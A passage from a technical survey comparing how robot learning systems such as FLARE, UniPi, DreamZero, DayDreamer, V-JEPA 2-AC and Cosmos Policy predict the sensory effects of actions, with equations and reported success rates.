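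A network can also do well on such a loss without predicting much. If 95% of a scene stays the same, copying the current features gives a nearly perfect prediction for that 95%. Chi and colleagues designed PreWAM to counter this. Its predictor receives the current features Z, outputs a change D, and gives Z + D as the future features. The loss then has two parts, one for the future features and one for the change itself:

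L_world = [1 − cos(Z + D, Z')] + 0.5 × SmoothL1(D, Z' − Z)

Z' stands for the features of the recorded future frames, and SmoothL1 measures the size of an error. If a network merely copies the present, it outputs D = 0, and the second term penalises it wherever something moved. PreWAM learns from human videos with this loss alone, and its predictor does not run when the robot acts. Separating the change from the background makes the network learn about motion, but does not identify which part of the motion the robot caused.

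### A prediction that sees the draft action

FLARE comes closer to a forward model. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, started with a flow-matching policy like π0, which refines a noisy draft of an action chunk. They added 32 learned "future tokens" to the network that does the refining, and trained these tokens to match an embedding of the observation at the end of the chunk:

L = L_flow − λ × cos(f(o, s, A^τ), g(o'))

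L_flow is the usual flow-matching loss and λ is 0.2. The function f gives the output of the future tokens, s is the robot's state, and A^τ is the draft. The function g turns the later observation o' into a compact embedding, which Zheng and colleagues had trained to contain the information needed to choose actions.

The future tokens exchange information with the tokens for the draft. As with π0, a share τ of each training draft comes from the demonstrator's chunk and the rest is noise, so the prediction can depend more strongly on the action as τ rises. Suppose again that half of the demonstrators moved 1 cm and half moved 2 cm, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. At τ = 0.9, the draft is about 0.9 cm for the first group and 1.8 cm for the second, give or take 0.1 cm, which clearly identifies the movement that led to the future the network has to predict. At τ = 0.1, the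 averages are 0.1 and 0.2 cm, give or take 0.9 cm, so the draft contains almost no information about which movement was made.

FLARE's objective therefore ranges from passive prediction, when the draft is mostly noise, to something like p(o' | o, a), when the draft is nearly finished. The draft also covers all the actions up to the predicted moment, whereas GR-1 predicts a frame that depends on actions it hasn't chosen. When FLARE controls a robot, it refines the draft in four steps, and at each step the action tokens can use what the future tokens have computed. In principle, the network could estimate the result of a draft's actions and use that estimate to correct the draft.

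Even so, the training data pair each situation only with the action a demonstrator chose. The embedding might also leave out sensory effects that don't matter for choosing the next action, such as the exact shift of the background.

The loss improved performance. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, FLARE's policy succeeded 70.1% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the same network trained only on actions. On 24 tasks with a simulated humanoid, the rates were 55.0% and 44.0%, and training the actions-only policy for twice as long did not help. On a real humanoid, the actions-only policy often knocked over a can or bottle close to its hand, while FLARE's policy learned to move around or over it. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the policy's reasoning about the future.

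FLARE can also learn from human video, which weakens that explanation. For five new objects, Zheng and colleagues added 150 first-person human demonstrations per object and trained on them with the alignment loss alone. The policy also trained on ten robot demonstrations per object and reached 80% success, about twice the rate of a policy trained only on data with recorded actions. The human videos included no robot actions, so the future tokens could learn only passive prediction from them, yet the videos still helped a great deal. A more direct test would be to retrain the policy with the future tokens blocked from seeing the draft. If its performance stayed the same, the improvement would not depend on predicting the effects of particular actions. Zheng and colleagues varied the embedding, the layer and the weight of the loss, but did not run this test.

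## Generating a video first and inferring the actions

Unlike GR-1, some policies work out their actions from the frames they predict. A video model generates a short video of the task being done, and an inverse dynamics model then infers which actions would produce the movement in it. In a tutorial, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, call this *imagine-then-execute*. In the notation used so far, its two steps are

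o' ~ p(o' | o, l), then a ~ p(a | o, o')

where "~" means "sampled from". These are passive video prediction and inverse dynamics, whose product is one of the two ways of splitting p(a, o' | o, l). A robot can therefore act on predictions without having a forward model.

### UniPi

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, introduced UniPi, the starting point for much of this work. It controls a robot in four steps:

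1. A video model receives the current camera image and an instruction, and generates a few widely spaced frames of the task.
2. A further pass fills in the frames between them.
3. A small inverse dynamics model infers an action for each step of the video.
4. The robot carries out the whole sequence open-loop.

On simulated block-arranging tasks with new combinations of instructions, UniPi placed blocks correctly 60% of the time and satisfied relations such as "left of" 46% of the time. The best of four other methods scored 13% and 10%. Training UniPi's video model with the first frame as an input, which tied the video to the actual scene, raised success on familiar placement tasks from 13% to 52%. Generating a detailed video could take a minute, so replanning after every action was impractical.

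Du and colleagues deliberately left out a forward model. A model of how states follow from actions depends on the robot's set of actions, which makes it hard to share between robots. Video has the same format for every robot, so they kept actions out of the planner to make it "environment and agent agnostic". Only the inverse dynamics model is specific to a robot, and it can learn from a smaller, separate set of recordings, including ones in which the robot acts clumsily.

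### Acting on unfinished videos

Later systems skip most of the video generation. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models are Scalable Learners for Robotic Manipulation*, trained image prediction and action inference together in one network, Seer. A foresight token predicts the camera images n steps ahead, and an action token outputs the actions in between. The action token uses the foresight token's internal representation rather than a finished image. The foresight token receives no information from the action token, so the predicted image can't depend on the chosen actions. Seer succeeded in 87.7% of trials on ten long simulated tasks, and OpenVLA in 54.0%. In CALVIN's unfamiliar environment, Seer completed an average of 4.28 of five instructions, and GR-1 completed 3.06.

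Part of Seer's pretraining comes closer to a forward model. Some recordings have no instruction because they show people moving the robot around without a task. For these, Tian and colleagues give the foresight token the robot's state from just after the frame it has to predict. Seer then learns to predict what the cameras will show once the arm has reached a given position. The only difference from a forward model is that Seer takes the position reached instead of the command, which matters little when the arm moves as commanded. When Seer controls a robot, however, an instruction replaces the future state, and the prediction is passive again.

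In *Video Prediction Policy*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a video generator on about 370,000 recordings of people and robots handling objects, then froze it. When the robot needs to act, the generator makes a single pass over the current image, the instruction and pure noise in place of the future frames. One pass doesn't produce a clear video, but the generator's internal features already contain a rough course of events. A diffusion policy turns these features into an action chunk. Hu and colleagues think the policy learns to do this by implicitly tracking the arm through the predicted features. Their policy completed 4.33 of five instructions on average in the same CALVIN test, compared with 0.92 for UniPi.

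In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025) also trained an action decoder on the internal features of a frozen video model. Their policy succeeded in 93.9% of trials on LIBERO, compared with 85.9% for a VLA with an identical decoder on top of a vision-language network. Mimic-video's decoder matched that VLA's best result with a tenth of the action data.

To find out which step is harder, Pai and colleagues gave the decoder features of the real future frames instead of predicted ones. Success became nearly perfect, so inferring the actions is easy once the future is known. But more complete predictions did not help on another simulated benchmark, where the best average result came from running the video model once on pure noise, as Video Prediction Policy does. Pai and colleagues suspect that completed videos contain artefacts that were absent from the decoder's training data.

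In *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues explain the advantage of this design as a trade-off between bias and variance. Errors in the predicted future bias the action, but the prediction also narrows the choice of actions, which reduces variance and helps most when demonstrations are scarce. This explanation does not require the robot to have a model of what its commands do.

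*Visual Cue Guided Video Planning for Generalizable Robot Navigation* (2026) still uses the original two-step design, applying it to a robot that drives around. Its inverse dynamics model receives the optical flow between predicted frames, which records how far each part of the image moves. The robot carries out several inferred actions, takes new images and generates a new video, so it corrects its plan far more often than UniPi did.

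### The robot in its own video

The videos these pipelines generate show the arm accurately enough for a decoder to recover its movement, so the pipelines partly model the robot as well as the world. But the video model predicts the arm's motion the same way it predicts the cup's, from how such objects typically move in the recordings. It has no input for a command, so it can't be used to predict how the arm would respond to a different one.

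A person watching a recording of their own hand could predict the next frame in the same way without knowing the hand was theirs. The robot's appearance in the video is therefore weak evidence for AE-2, which depends on whether any part of the system links commands to their effects. In these pipelines, only the inverse dynamics model could do that.

### What an inverse model shares with a forward model

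Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(a | o, o') ∝ p(o' | o, a) × p(a | o)

The symbol ∝ means that the two sides differ only by a factor that is the same for every action. The first term on the right is the forward model. The second is how often each action occurs in the training data after this observation. Dividing the equation for one action by the equation for another removes the common factor:

p(a₁ | o, o') / p(a₂ | o, o') = [p(o' | o, a₁) / p(o' | o, a₂)] × [p(a₁ | o) / p(a₂ | o)]

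A perfect inverse model, combined with how often each action occurs, thus determines how much more likely one action is than another to produce a given image. *Giving Robots a Hand* (2023) gives a simple example in which an object moves to the right in a wrist camera's view, so the hand must be moving to the left. A forward model uses the same relationship to predict that the object will move right in the image when the hand moves left.

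The training data determine how much of the inverse model's output comes from this regularity. In *IRIS* (2026), the inverse model first learns from random movements. If all actions are equally common, the last bracket equals 1, and the output depends only on what the actions do. Random choices also avoid the problem Ortega and colleagues described, because they carry no information about what a demonstrator knew. *EVO-WAM* (2026) includes failed attempts in the training data, since a failed attempt still pairs a movement with the actions that caused it.

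However, the inverse model gives only the ratio between the probabilities that different actions would lead to an image. A ratio of two could mean probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, or 0.002 and 0.001. A forward model would distinguish an expected result from a very unlikely one, but the inverse model gives the same output in both cases.

An inverse model can also ignore most of the image. Write r' for the arm's next position and c' for the cup's. Then

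p(r', c' | o, a) = p(r' | o, a) × p(c' | o, a, r')

If each arm position can result from only one action, the arm position alone identifies the action, and the last term doesn't affect the inverse model's answer. Suppose the gripper pushes a cup with the command "move 2 cm". Whether the cup slides or tips over, the inverse model can correctly infer "2 cm" from the gripper without having learned how a push affects a cup.

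The inverse model in *WoW* (2025) infers the gripper's movement from a frame and the optical flow to the next one. It learned from 646,000 image-action pairs that densely cover the arm's reach, which helps it recognise arm movements but doesn't require it to predict what happens to objects. *Giving Robots a Hand* notes that, with a wrist camera, standard methods for calculating the camera's path from its images could recover the movement without a learned model.

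### Two commands, one image

An inverse model also has difficulty when two actions lead to the same image. Suppose a gripper takes a target width as its command and closes on a rigid mug 8 cm wide. The commands "close to 6 cm" and "close to 4 cm" both leave the fingers 8 cm apart, because the mug stops them. The gripper squeezes harder under the second command, but the camera can't show this.

A forward model simply predicts the same image for both commands. For the inverse model, the effects cancel out of the ratio, leaving only how often demonstrators gave each command. If 90% of demonstrators commanded 6 cm and 10% commanded 4 cm, the correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, which describe the demonstrators' habits and not the gripper. An inverse model trained to minimise squared error would output the average, 5.8 cm, which no demonstrator commanded.

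*IRIS* avoids such averages by using a diffusion policy as its inverse model, which can represent several possible answers. It notes that cases with several possible answers are especially common during contact or when the cameras miss part of the scene. *StableIDM* (2026) addresses a related case, where the edge of the frame cuts off part of the arm.

The looser of the two grips might let the mug slip when the arm lifts it. A forward model that also received the earlier command could predict this, but one that received only the image of the closed gripper could not.

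### A forward model in the weights

Some networks learn both to predict the next observation from an action and to infer the action from the next observation. *Unified World Models* (Zhu, Yu et al., 2025) trained one diffusion transformer on triples of current observation, action chunk and next observation. The network receives a clean current observation, along with a noised action chunk and a noised next observation, and estimates the noise in both. Training chooses the two noise levels independently, from 0 (clean) to T (pure noise), so the network practises every combination.

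A clean input supplies information, while pure noise supplies none. At run time one can therefore select any of the four distributions by setting the noise levels:

| Use | Action | Next observation | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | denoise from T to 0 | keep at T | p(a \| o) |
| Video prediction | keep at T | denoise from T to 0 | p(o' \| o) |
| Forward model | supply clean | denoise from T to 0 | p(o' \| o, a) |
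| Inverse dynamics model | denoise from T to 0 | supply clean | p(a \| o, o') |

In the cup example, supplying the clean actions "2 cm right" and "1 cm right" with the same starting image should produce shifts of 40 and 20 pixels. The weights do not change between these uses.

To control the robot, Zhu and colleagues keep the next observation at pure noise and denoise only the action. The weights contain the forward model, but the policy runs without it. The action and image tokens still exchange information, so the network might estimate the outcome along the way, but it doesn't have to, and the policy never receives a finished prediction.

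Zhu and colleagues checked the forward mode by supplying recorded actions, and the generated images closely resembled the recorded ones. But, as with GR-1 and GR-2, a passive predictor can pass this test when demonstrators behave alike, so supplying actions the demonstrators did not take would be more informative. Zhu and colleagues tested the inverse mode more directly by giving it future images from recorded demonstrations to follow. Within the length of each demonstration, it completed two simulated tasks 65% and 55% of the time, compared with 47% and 26% for the policy mode.

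The model also worked well as a policy. After pretraining on 2,000 robot recordings and fine-tuning on each task, it succeeded in an average of 76% of trials on five real tasks in familiar conditions, compared with 52% for a diffusion policy and 60% for GR-1. Zhu and colleagues attribute its success to what it learned about the causal relationship between actions and images, but two of their other results make that explanation less certain. Without pretraining, the model did about as well as the diffusion policy. Adding 2,000 recordings without actions, which can train only passive prediction, raised the average from 76% to 83%.

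*Motus* (2025) offers a similar set of modes in a larger system. It lets separately pretrained networks for understanding language and images, for video and for actions exchange information, and it controls the noise in each kind of data separately. It also learns "latent actions", compact codes for the motion between frames, which allow it to use videos without recorded commands. A prediction based on such a code describes what follows a visible motion, so predicting the effects of the robot's own output also requires a link from commands to motions.

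### Generating video and actions together

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduced DreamZero and popularised the term *world action model* (WAM) for policies that predict both future observations and actions. DreamZero is a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, built on a video generator. It takes an instruction, past and current camera frames and the robot's current joint readings, and denoises the next stretch of video and the matching action chunk together. It produces about seven chunks a second. In tests on real robots, it made more than twice as much progress as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new environments.

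Ye and colleagues write DreamZero's output as video prediction multiplied by inverse dynamics. That equation doesn't show how the network works, because the chain rule also splits the same joint distribution into a policy and a forward model. A perfect joint model thus implies a forward model for any action the policy might choose. To get its prediction for a particular action, though, one would have to generate many video-action pairs and keep only those with that action.

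Supplying a clean action would be quicker, but the standard version of DreamZero is not trained for this. It adds the same amount of noise to the video and the actions in a chunk, so its predicted frames can depend at most on an equally noisy draft of the actions. FLARE also predicts from a noisy draft of the actions, but it predicts a compact code instead of denoising a video alongside the draft.

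DreamZero's transfer between bodies suggests that much of its knowledge is not about its own commands. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, gave a relative improvement of over 42% in its progress on unseen tasks, even though the videos came with no action data. It also adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of undirected practice data. It apparently learns quickly how a new body's commands relate to the images, but an inverse dynamics model would be enough to explain that.

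LingBot-VA takes more account of what the robot has done. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, arrange frames and actions in one sequence, with four actions after each frame. A large video network and a smaller action network process them with separate weights but shared attention. For each new chunk of K frames, with z as the compressed code of a frame, the model works in this order:

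z(t+1), …, z(t+K) ~ p( · | frames up to t, actions before t)

a(t), …, a(t+K−1) ~ p( · | predicted frames, earlier frames, earlier actions)

The predicted frames depend only on the robot's earlier actions. The model then generates the actions for the new chunk to fit those frames. By these equations, choosing a different next action could not change the prediction, although Li and colleagues also describe the video and action networks as conditioning on each other.

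Earlier actions can still affect the predicted frames. In the mug example, LingBot-VA would receive the command that set the grip, so it could learn that the mug will slip when the arm lifts it. The model can also compute a new chunk while the robot is still carrying out the last one. If the frame prediction takes those unfinished actions as input before the camera has shown their effects, it acts as a forward model for them.

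The systems so far compare as follows:

| System | Actions that can influence the predicted frames | What the action prediction uses |
|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | none | no predicted frames |
| UniPi | none | finished frames |
| Seer | none | internal representation of a future frame |
| Video Prediction Policy, mimic-video | none | features of an unfinished video |
| LingBot-VA | earlier actions | predicted frames |
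| DreamZero | at most an equally noisy draft | frames still being denoised |
| Unified World Models, forward mode | the specified action | not applicable |
| Unified World Models, policy mode | no finished frames | pure noise in place of the next image |

Both DreamZero and LingBot-VA take in real observations as the robot moves. DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in its memory with the frames the cameras recorded. This stops errors from building up, but it overwrites the prediction at the point where comparing the two could have shown that something had gone wrong.

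### Predicting the body's response

A command may also differ from the resulting movement. This is obvious in humanoid robots, where a lower-level controller may alter a commanded reach to keep the robot balanced. *HWAM* (Yang, Rong and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a policy to generate each action together with the body state that the sensors should measure after it.

HWAM's training alternates between three tasks, using attention masks to control which information is available in each. The first task is to predict future video from given actions and the resulting body states. This makes HWAM a forward model, though it receives the body's response as an input. The second is to infer the actions and body states from video. The third is to generate actions and body states from the current observation alone. Only the third runs when the robot acts, so HWAM does not use its visual forward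 model at run time, much as in Unified World Models. Zhang and colleagues note more generally that a WAM need not contain a separate world model when it acts.

Unlike Unified World Models, HWAM still predicts the robot's body state at run time. The network denoises each action and the expected body state together, so the expected state can influence the choice of action. (Cosmos Policy also generates future joint readings and images with its actions.) VLASH's roll-forward assumes that the arm will reach its target, whereas HWAM can learn from recordings how the body tends to fall short. But the robot sends only the actions to its controller, and Yang and colleagues describe no step that compares the expected state with the measured one.

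On a candy-picking task with a real humanoid, HWAM succeeded in 70.6% of trials, compared with 43.3% for Fast-WAM, which, like HWAM, predicts video only during training. HWAM adds both the body states and new training tasks, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from predicting the robot's own response.

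## World models that predict the result of each candidate action

Some robots use a forward model while they act, unlike Unified World Models and HWAM, which contain visual forward models but leave them unused at run time. An early example is *visual foresight*, which Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine presented in 2017. Their robot used a network to predict video from the current image and each of many proposed series of actions. It began to carry out the best series, then repeated the process with a new image. Engineers call this procedure *model-predictive control*. Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) point out in *DayDreamer* that visual foresight handled only short tasks and needed a lot of computing, because the robot had to generate images while it planned.

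### DayDreamer

Wu and colleagues avoided that cost by predicting a compact internal state instead of images. They ran an existing algorithm, Dreamer, on four physical robots, which learned from their own trial and error without demonstrations or a simulator. Dreamer's world model is a *recurrent state-space model*. With x for the sensor readings and s for the internal state, it consists of four networks:

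- The encoder estimates s(t) from the previous state s(t−1), the last action a(t−1) and the new readings x(t).
- The dynamics network predicts s(t) from s(t−1) and a(t−1) alone.
- The decoder reconstructs the readings x(t) from s(t).
- The reward network predicts the reward from the state.

The dynamics network is a forward model that outputs a state, and the decoder can turn that state into the image the camera should record. Wu and colleagues decoded some predictions to inspect them, and in one decoded sequence a stationary orange ball turned green.

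Dreamer learns how to behave inside this model. An *actor* network chooses an action for each state, and a *critic* network estimates the rewards still to come. Starting from a state, the dynamics network predicts what would follow the actor's choices over 16 steps. The robot doesn't have to move for these *imagined rollouts*, and a single graphics card can process about 16,000 of them at once. Training changes the actor to increase

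V(t) = r(t) + γ [(1 − λ) v(s(t+1)) + λ V(t+1)]

Here r is the predicted reward, v is the critic's estimate, and γ discounts later rewards. A λ near 0 gives more weight to the critic's estimate for the next state, and a λ near 1 gives more weight to rewards predicted further ahead.

For the two robots with continuous actions, training also backpropagates gradients of the predicted rewards through the dynamics network to find how a slightly different command would have changed those rewards. The forward model thus translates sensed errors into corrected commands, a step that Wolpert and colleagues considered hard for an animal.

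The robots also generated their own data, so Dreamer, unlike PaLM-E's policy unit, learned from the effects of its own outputs. Wu and colleagues used the same settings for all four robots:

| Robot | Senses | Task | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, four-legged | joint angles, orientation, rotation speed | roll over, stand up and walk | 1 hour | walked at the target speed |
| UR5 arm | camera, joint and gripper readings | move three balls between bins | 8 hours | 2.5 objects a minute, close to a person with a joystick |
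| XArm | colour and depth camera, joint and gripper readings | move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 3.1 objects a minute, similar to a person |
| Sphero Ollie, wheeled | overhead camera | drive to a fixed spot | 2 hours | reached the spot and stayed near it |

Methods without a world model did worse on the first three robots. The one tested on the A1 learned to roll over but not to stand, and those tested on the arms learned only to grasp an object and drop it back into the same bin.

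Once the A1 could walk, Wu and colleagues repeatedly knocked it over with a large pole. Within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to roll back onto its feet quickly after hard ones. The robot kept learning throughout, so data from each push changed the world model and the actor. This single run shows fast relearning, but not whether the robot recognised a push by comparing its sensors with a prediction. The XArm adapted similarly but more slowly. Its performance collapsed when sunlight fell across a scene it had learned at night, and it took about five hours to recover.

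### Combining a prediction with a new image

Dreamer does not compare candidate actions while the robot moves. At each step the encoder updates the state and the actor outputs one action for it. The knowledge of what actions do is still useful at this point, because the encoder receives the last action and the previous state along with the new readings. Estimating a hidden state in this way is called *filtering*. The exact rule is

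p(s(t) | readings up to t, actions before t) ∝ p(x(t) | s(t)) × Σ p(s(t) | s(t−1), a(t−1)) × p(s(t−1) | readings and actions before that)

The sum over all possible previous states gives the prediction from the last action, and the first factor on the right corrects it with the new readings. The Kalman filter is a special case of this rule, and Wu and colleagues describe Dreamer's world model as having the structure of a "deep Kalman filter".

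The wheeled robot shows why the action matters. It looks the same from the front and the back, so the overhead image doesn't reveal which way it is facing. Suppose it is equally likely to be facing left or right, and it receives the command to drive forward. If it faces left, it will move left in the image with probability 0.9, and if it faces right, with probability 0.1, since it may still be rolling from an earlier command. The next image shows that it moved left. The probability that it faces left is now

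0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

If the command had been to reverse, the same two images would have given a probability of 0.1. An observer who saw only the images would have no reason to favour either direction.

This comes close to meeting AE-2, because the system would use the link between its commands and their sensory effects to interpret what it sees. It also resembles Friedrich and colleagues' network, where the controller acts on a state estimate of this kind. Butlin and colleagues were unsure whether the learned forward models in robots were used for anything besides planning. In Dreamer, at least, such a model is designed to contribute to perception too.

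The trained network may not make much use of the last action. The encoder only approximates the filtering rule, and it can ignore the last action when one image shows everything that matters. The wheeled robot most needed its history, yet DrQ-v2, which has no world model, did about as well on that task. One could test the trained encoder by giving it a false last action and checking whether its state estimate changed. Unlike a Kalman filter, the encoder has no separate step that subtracts the predicted reading from the real one, so any comparison would have to happen inside the network.

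### V-JEPA 2-AC

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trains visual perception and prediction of actions' effects in two separate stages. The first stage uses more than a million hours of internet video with parts hidden. It trains an encoder of about a billion parameters together with a predictor that fills in the features of the hidden parts. This stage includes no robot actions, so it can teach only passive prediction.

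Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters, called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". They used less than 62 hours of recordings, including failed attempts, from Droid, a dataset in which people steer a Franka arm remotely. The encoder turns each frame into a 16 × 16 grid of features z, with 1,408 numbers at each position. The predictor receives these features, the gripper's position and an action, and predicts the features ẑ of the frame a quarter of a second later. Training minimises the absolute difference between ẑ and that frame's actual features z. A second loss measures the error two steps ahead, when the predictor receives its own output as input, which reduces the build-up of errors.

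The recorded action is the measured change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening between two frames, not the command the operator gave. V-JEPA 2-AC therefore learns what the camera shows after the gripper has moved 2 cm, but it cannot learn from this data that a command to move 2 cm may fail because something is in the way. In the mug example, the commands to close to 6 cm and to 4 cm would appear in its training data as the same action, because the fingers stop at 8 cm both times.

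The model's predictions depend on the action. Assran and colleagues started from one image and gave the predictor the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed on a cup and once with it open. They trained a separate decoder to turn the predicted features into pictures. In these pictures, the cup moved with the arm when the gripper was closed and stayed where it was when the gripper was open. In a longer prediction, the cup ended up slightly lower than in a real recording.

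### Searching for the best movement

To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The encoder converts it to features z_g, and the planner looks for the actions that minimise

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

P is the predictor's output after T actions, starting from the current gripper position s and image features z. The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. In the robot tests T was 1, so the planner searched for the single movement that would make the next image most like the goal.

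V-JEPA 2-AC searches with the *cross-entropy method*, which narrows down random guesses. Suppose the gripper should move 4 cm to the right, and the first four guesses are −2, 1, 3 and 6 cm. If the predictor is accurate, the predicted results of 3 and 6 come closest to the goal image. Their average is 4.5, so the next guesses cluster around it, such as 2.5, 3.8, 4.6 and 6.2. The best two now average 4.2. V-JEPA 2-AC makes 800 guesses per round, keeps the best ten, and does this for ten rounds. The robot then carries out the movement, takes a new image and starts again.

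Assran and colleagues tested it on two Franka arms in laboratories that do not appear in Droid. They compared it with Octo, a policy that they had fine-tuned on Droid by behaviour cloning and that also receives goal images. The table gives average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
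| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

For picking and placing, a person supplied two intermediate photographs as well as the final one. The planner therefore never had to work out that it should grasp the object before moving it. The two systems also differ in their encoders and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a forward model.

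Planning each movement takes 16 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so a pick-and-place attempt with 18 planned movements takes almost five minutes of computing. Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator they had adapted to take actions as input. Cosmos took four minutes per movement, even though it tested only a tenth as many candidate actions. In one laboratory, the robot reached its target position in 80% of trials when planning with Cosmos but never completed a pick-and-place task.

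### How the camera's position changes the prediction

A movement "to the right" is defined relative to the robot's base, while its effect on the image depends on where the camera is. V-JEPA 2-AC receives no information about the camera's position and has to infer it from the image, often without the base in view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

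They also measured how the camera's position affects the model's errors. They placed the camera at different angles around the table, between about 35 and 85 degrees from the robot's base, and recorded 200 random movements from each. For every pair of successive images, they searched for the movement that best explained the change according to V-JEPA 2-AC and compared it with the real one. The inferred movements were off by about 1.6 cm on average, for real movements of about 5 cm. Most of the error came from a rotation of the robot's axes in the model, by an angle that grew almost linearly as the camera moved.

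The model has therefore learned a real regularity between movements and images, but it applies it at the wrong angle when the view is unfamiliar. The fly with the rotated head had a similar problem, since its nervous system kept predicting visual flow for an upright head. The robot copes better because it plans again after each movement. If the target is a distance d away and the robot moves that far at an angle θ to the correct direction, it ends up 2d sin(θ/2) from the target. With an error of 30 degrees, successive movements reduce a distance of 10 cm to 5.2 cm, then 2.7, then 1.4. V-JEPA 2-AC behaved similarly in the reaching tests, moving closer to the goal at every step but by less than it could have. In one test, it also ranked a movement of about 5 cm best when 10 cm was correct. A robot that replans can succeed with a fairly inaccurate forward model, so its success rate is a poor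 measure of the model's accuracy.

Assran and colleagues suggest a remedy, which they did not use, in which the robot would make random movements, compare them with the ones the model infers, and rotate all later commands to match. This would adapt the system to its own view of its body. During planning, however, V-JEPA 2-AC starts each prediction from the current image and position alone, so the result of one movement doesn't improve its prediction for the next. Zhu notes more generally that a record of past actions and their results helps identify how an unfamiliar environment responds, even when the current state is fully visible.

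### Successors to V-JEPA 2-AC

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) scaled the approach up in *RoboJEPA*, training predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets that cover 12 kinds of robot and 6,692 hours of actions. For some robots, the action input is the command instead of the measured movement. The predictor can use up to eight earlier time steps of images and actions, so it could in principle learn from them how the current robot and camera respond.

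The prediction error fell with the amount of computing C used in training, according to

L(C) = E + A C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that more computing would not remove. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within about 0.001, on errors of around 0.2.

In simulation, models could move the gripper to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and could do so while holding an object after three times as many. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²² operations, and pushing an object towards a target took about 10²². In the pushing task, the robot's own position was the same in the starting and goal images, so the planner had only the object's position to go on. The models learned what an action does to the robot's own arm with far less training than they needed to learn what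 it does to other things. An inverse dynamics model can work with only the first kind of knowledge, but planning to push an object also requires the second.

Given only a photograph of the desired final state, the largest RoboJEPA model controlled a real Franka arm and grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. The VLA π0.5 scored 5%, 0% and 53% on the same tasks. Zholus and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, because the VLA received written instructions and had been fine-tuned on Droid, in which verbs such as "lift" are rare. The results still show that planning with a forward model and imitating demonstrations have different weaknesses. RoboJEPA takes several seconds to plan, even with multiple graphics processors.

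Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AD-WM*, compared their model directly with V-JEPA 2-AC. They kept the encoder, recordings and planner the same and changed only how the predictor learns. Their predictor outputs the change in the features, and an extra loss requires that a small network can recover the action from the current features z and the predicted ones ẑ':

L_inv = ‖g(z, ẑ') − e‖²

Here e is an encoding of the action, and g is the small network, an inverse dynamics model that Qiu and colleagues discard after training. A predictor that ignored the action would fail this test, even if it predicted the largely unchanged scene well. A second, similar loss recovers a normalised version of e.

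The robot with the new predictor completed 32 of 45 basic pick-and-place trials, and the one with V-JEPA 2-AC completed 19. When the goal photograph specified one of several objects, the robot with the new predictor scored 17 out of 27 for lifting and placing the right one, and the other scored 9. Qiu and colleagues did not randomise the order of the trials, and people supplied the intermediate goals. But little besides the predictor differed, so this is better evidence than the comparison with Octo that the robot's success depends on how well its predictions distinguish between actions.

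### Cosmos Policy

V-JEPA 2-AC and its successors search through movements from scratch, whereas *Cosmos Policy* (2026) starts with movements that a policy proposes. It adapts a video generator with 2 billion parameters to work on a sequence containing the current observation, an action chunk, the observation at the end of the chunk, and a value that estimates how likely the task is to succeed from there. The network's role depends on which parts of the sequence it receives and which it has to generate, much as it depends on the noise levels in Unified World Models. It acts as a policy when it receives only the current observation, and as a forward model when it also receives an action chunk.

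The direct version of the system uses the first role and executes the chunk without using its other outputs. On four real tasks with two arms, it earned an average score of 93.6. The planning version works in four steps:

1. The policy proposes several action chunks.
2. A second copy of the network predicts the future observation for each chunk, three times.
3. It estimates the value of each of those futures five times, which gives 15 estimates per chunk.
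4. The robot executes the chunk with the highest combined value.

The system combines the 15 estimates by checking whether most of them predict success or failure, then averaging only the estimates in that majority. If nine estimates are 0.9 and six are 0.1, the result is 0.9, while an ordinary average would be 0.58.

The second copy needed further training because demonstrations alone had taught the network little about failure. When the gripper was about to lose hold of the slider on a plastic bag, the original network could predict an image of the gripper still holding it. The developers trained the copy on 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks under various policies, including failed attempts. These failures helped to fill the gap that Pezzulo and colleagues expected in passively collected data.

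On difficult starting positions for two of the tasks, planning raised the average score by 12.5 points. A version that estimated the value of each chunk directly, without first predicting an observation, did less well. This second comparison is better evidence about forward models than the first, since both versions searched through proposals and learned from the same attempts. It suggests that predicting the observation made better use of a small amount of data. *Cosmos Policy* reports that planning each two-second chunk takes about five seconds. The robot executes the whole chunk open-loop to avoid planning more often.

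### Replanning as control

All of these systems can make predictions that depend on the robot's action and concern its sensory effects, and all but the direct version of Cosmos Policy have a use for them at run time. They differ in what the robot does with the prediction:

| System | Action the prediction depends on | What it predicts | Use at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DayDreamer | the last command | the current state, which can be decoded into sensor readings | estimating the current state |
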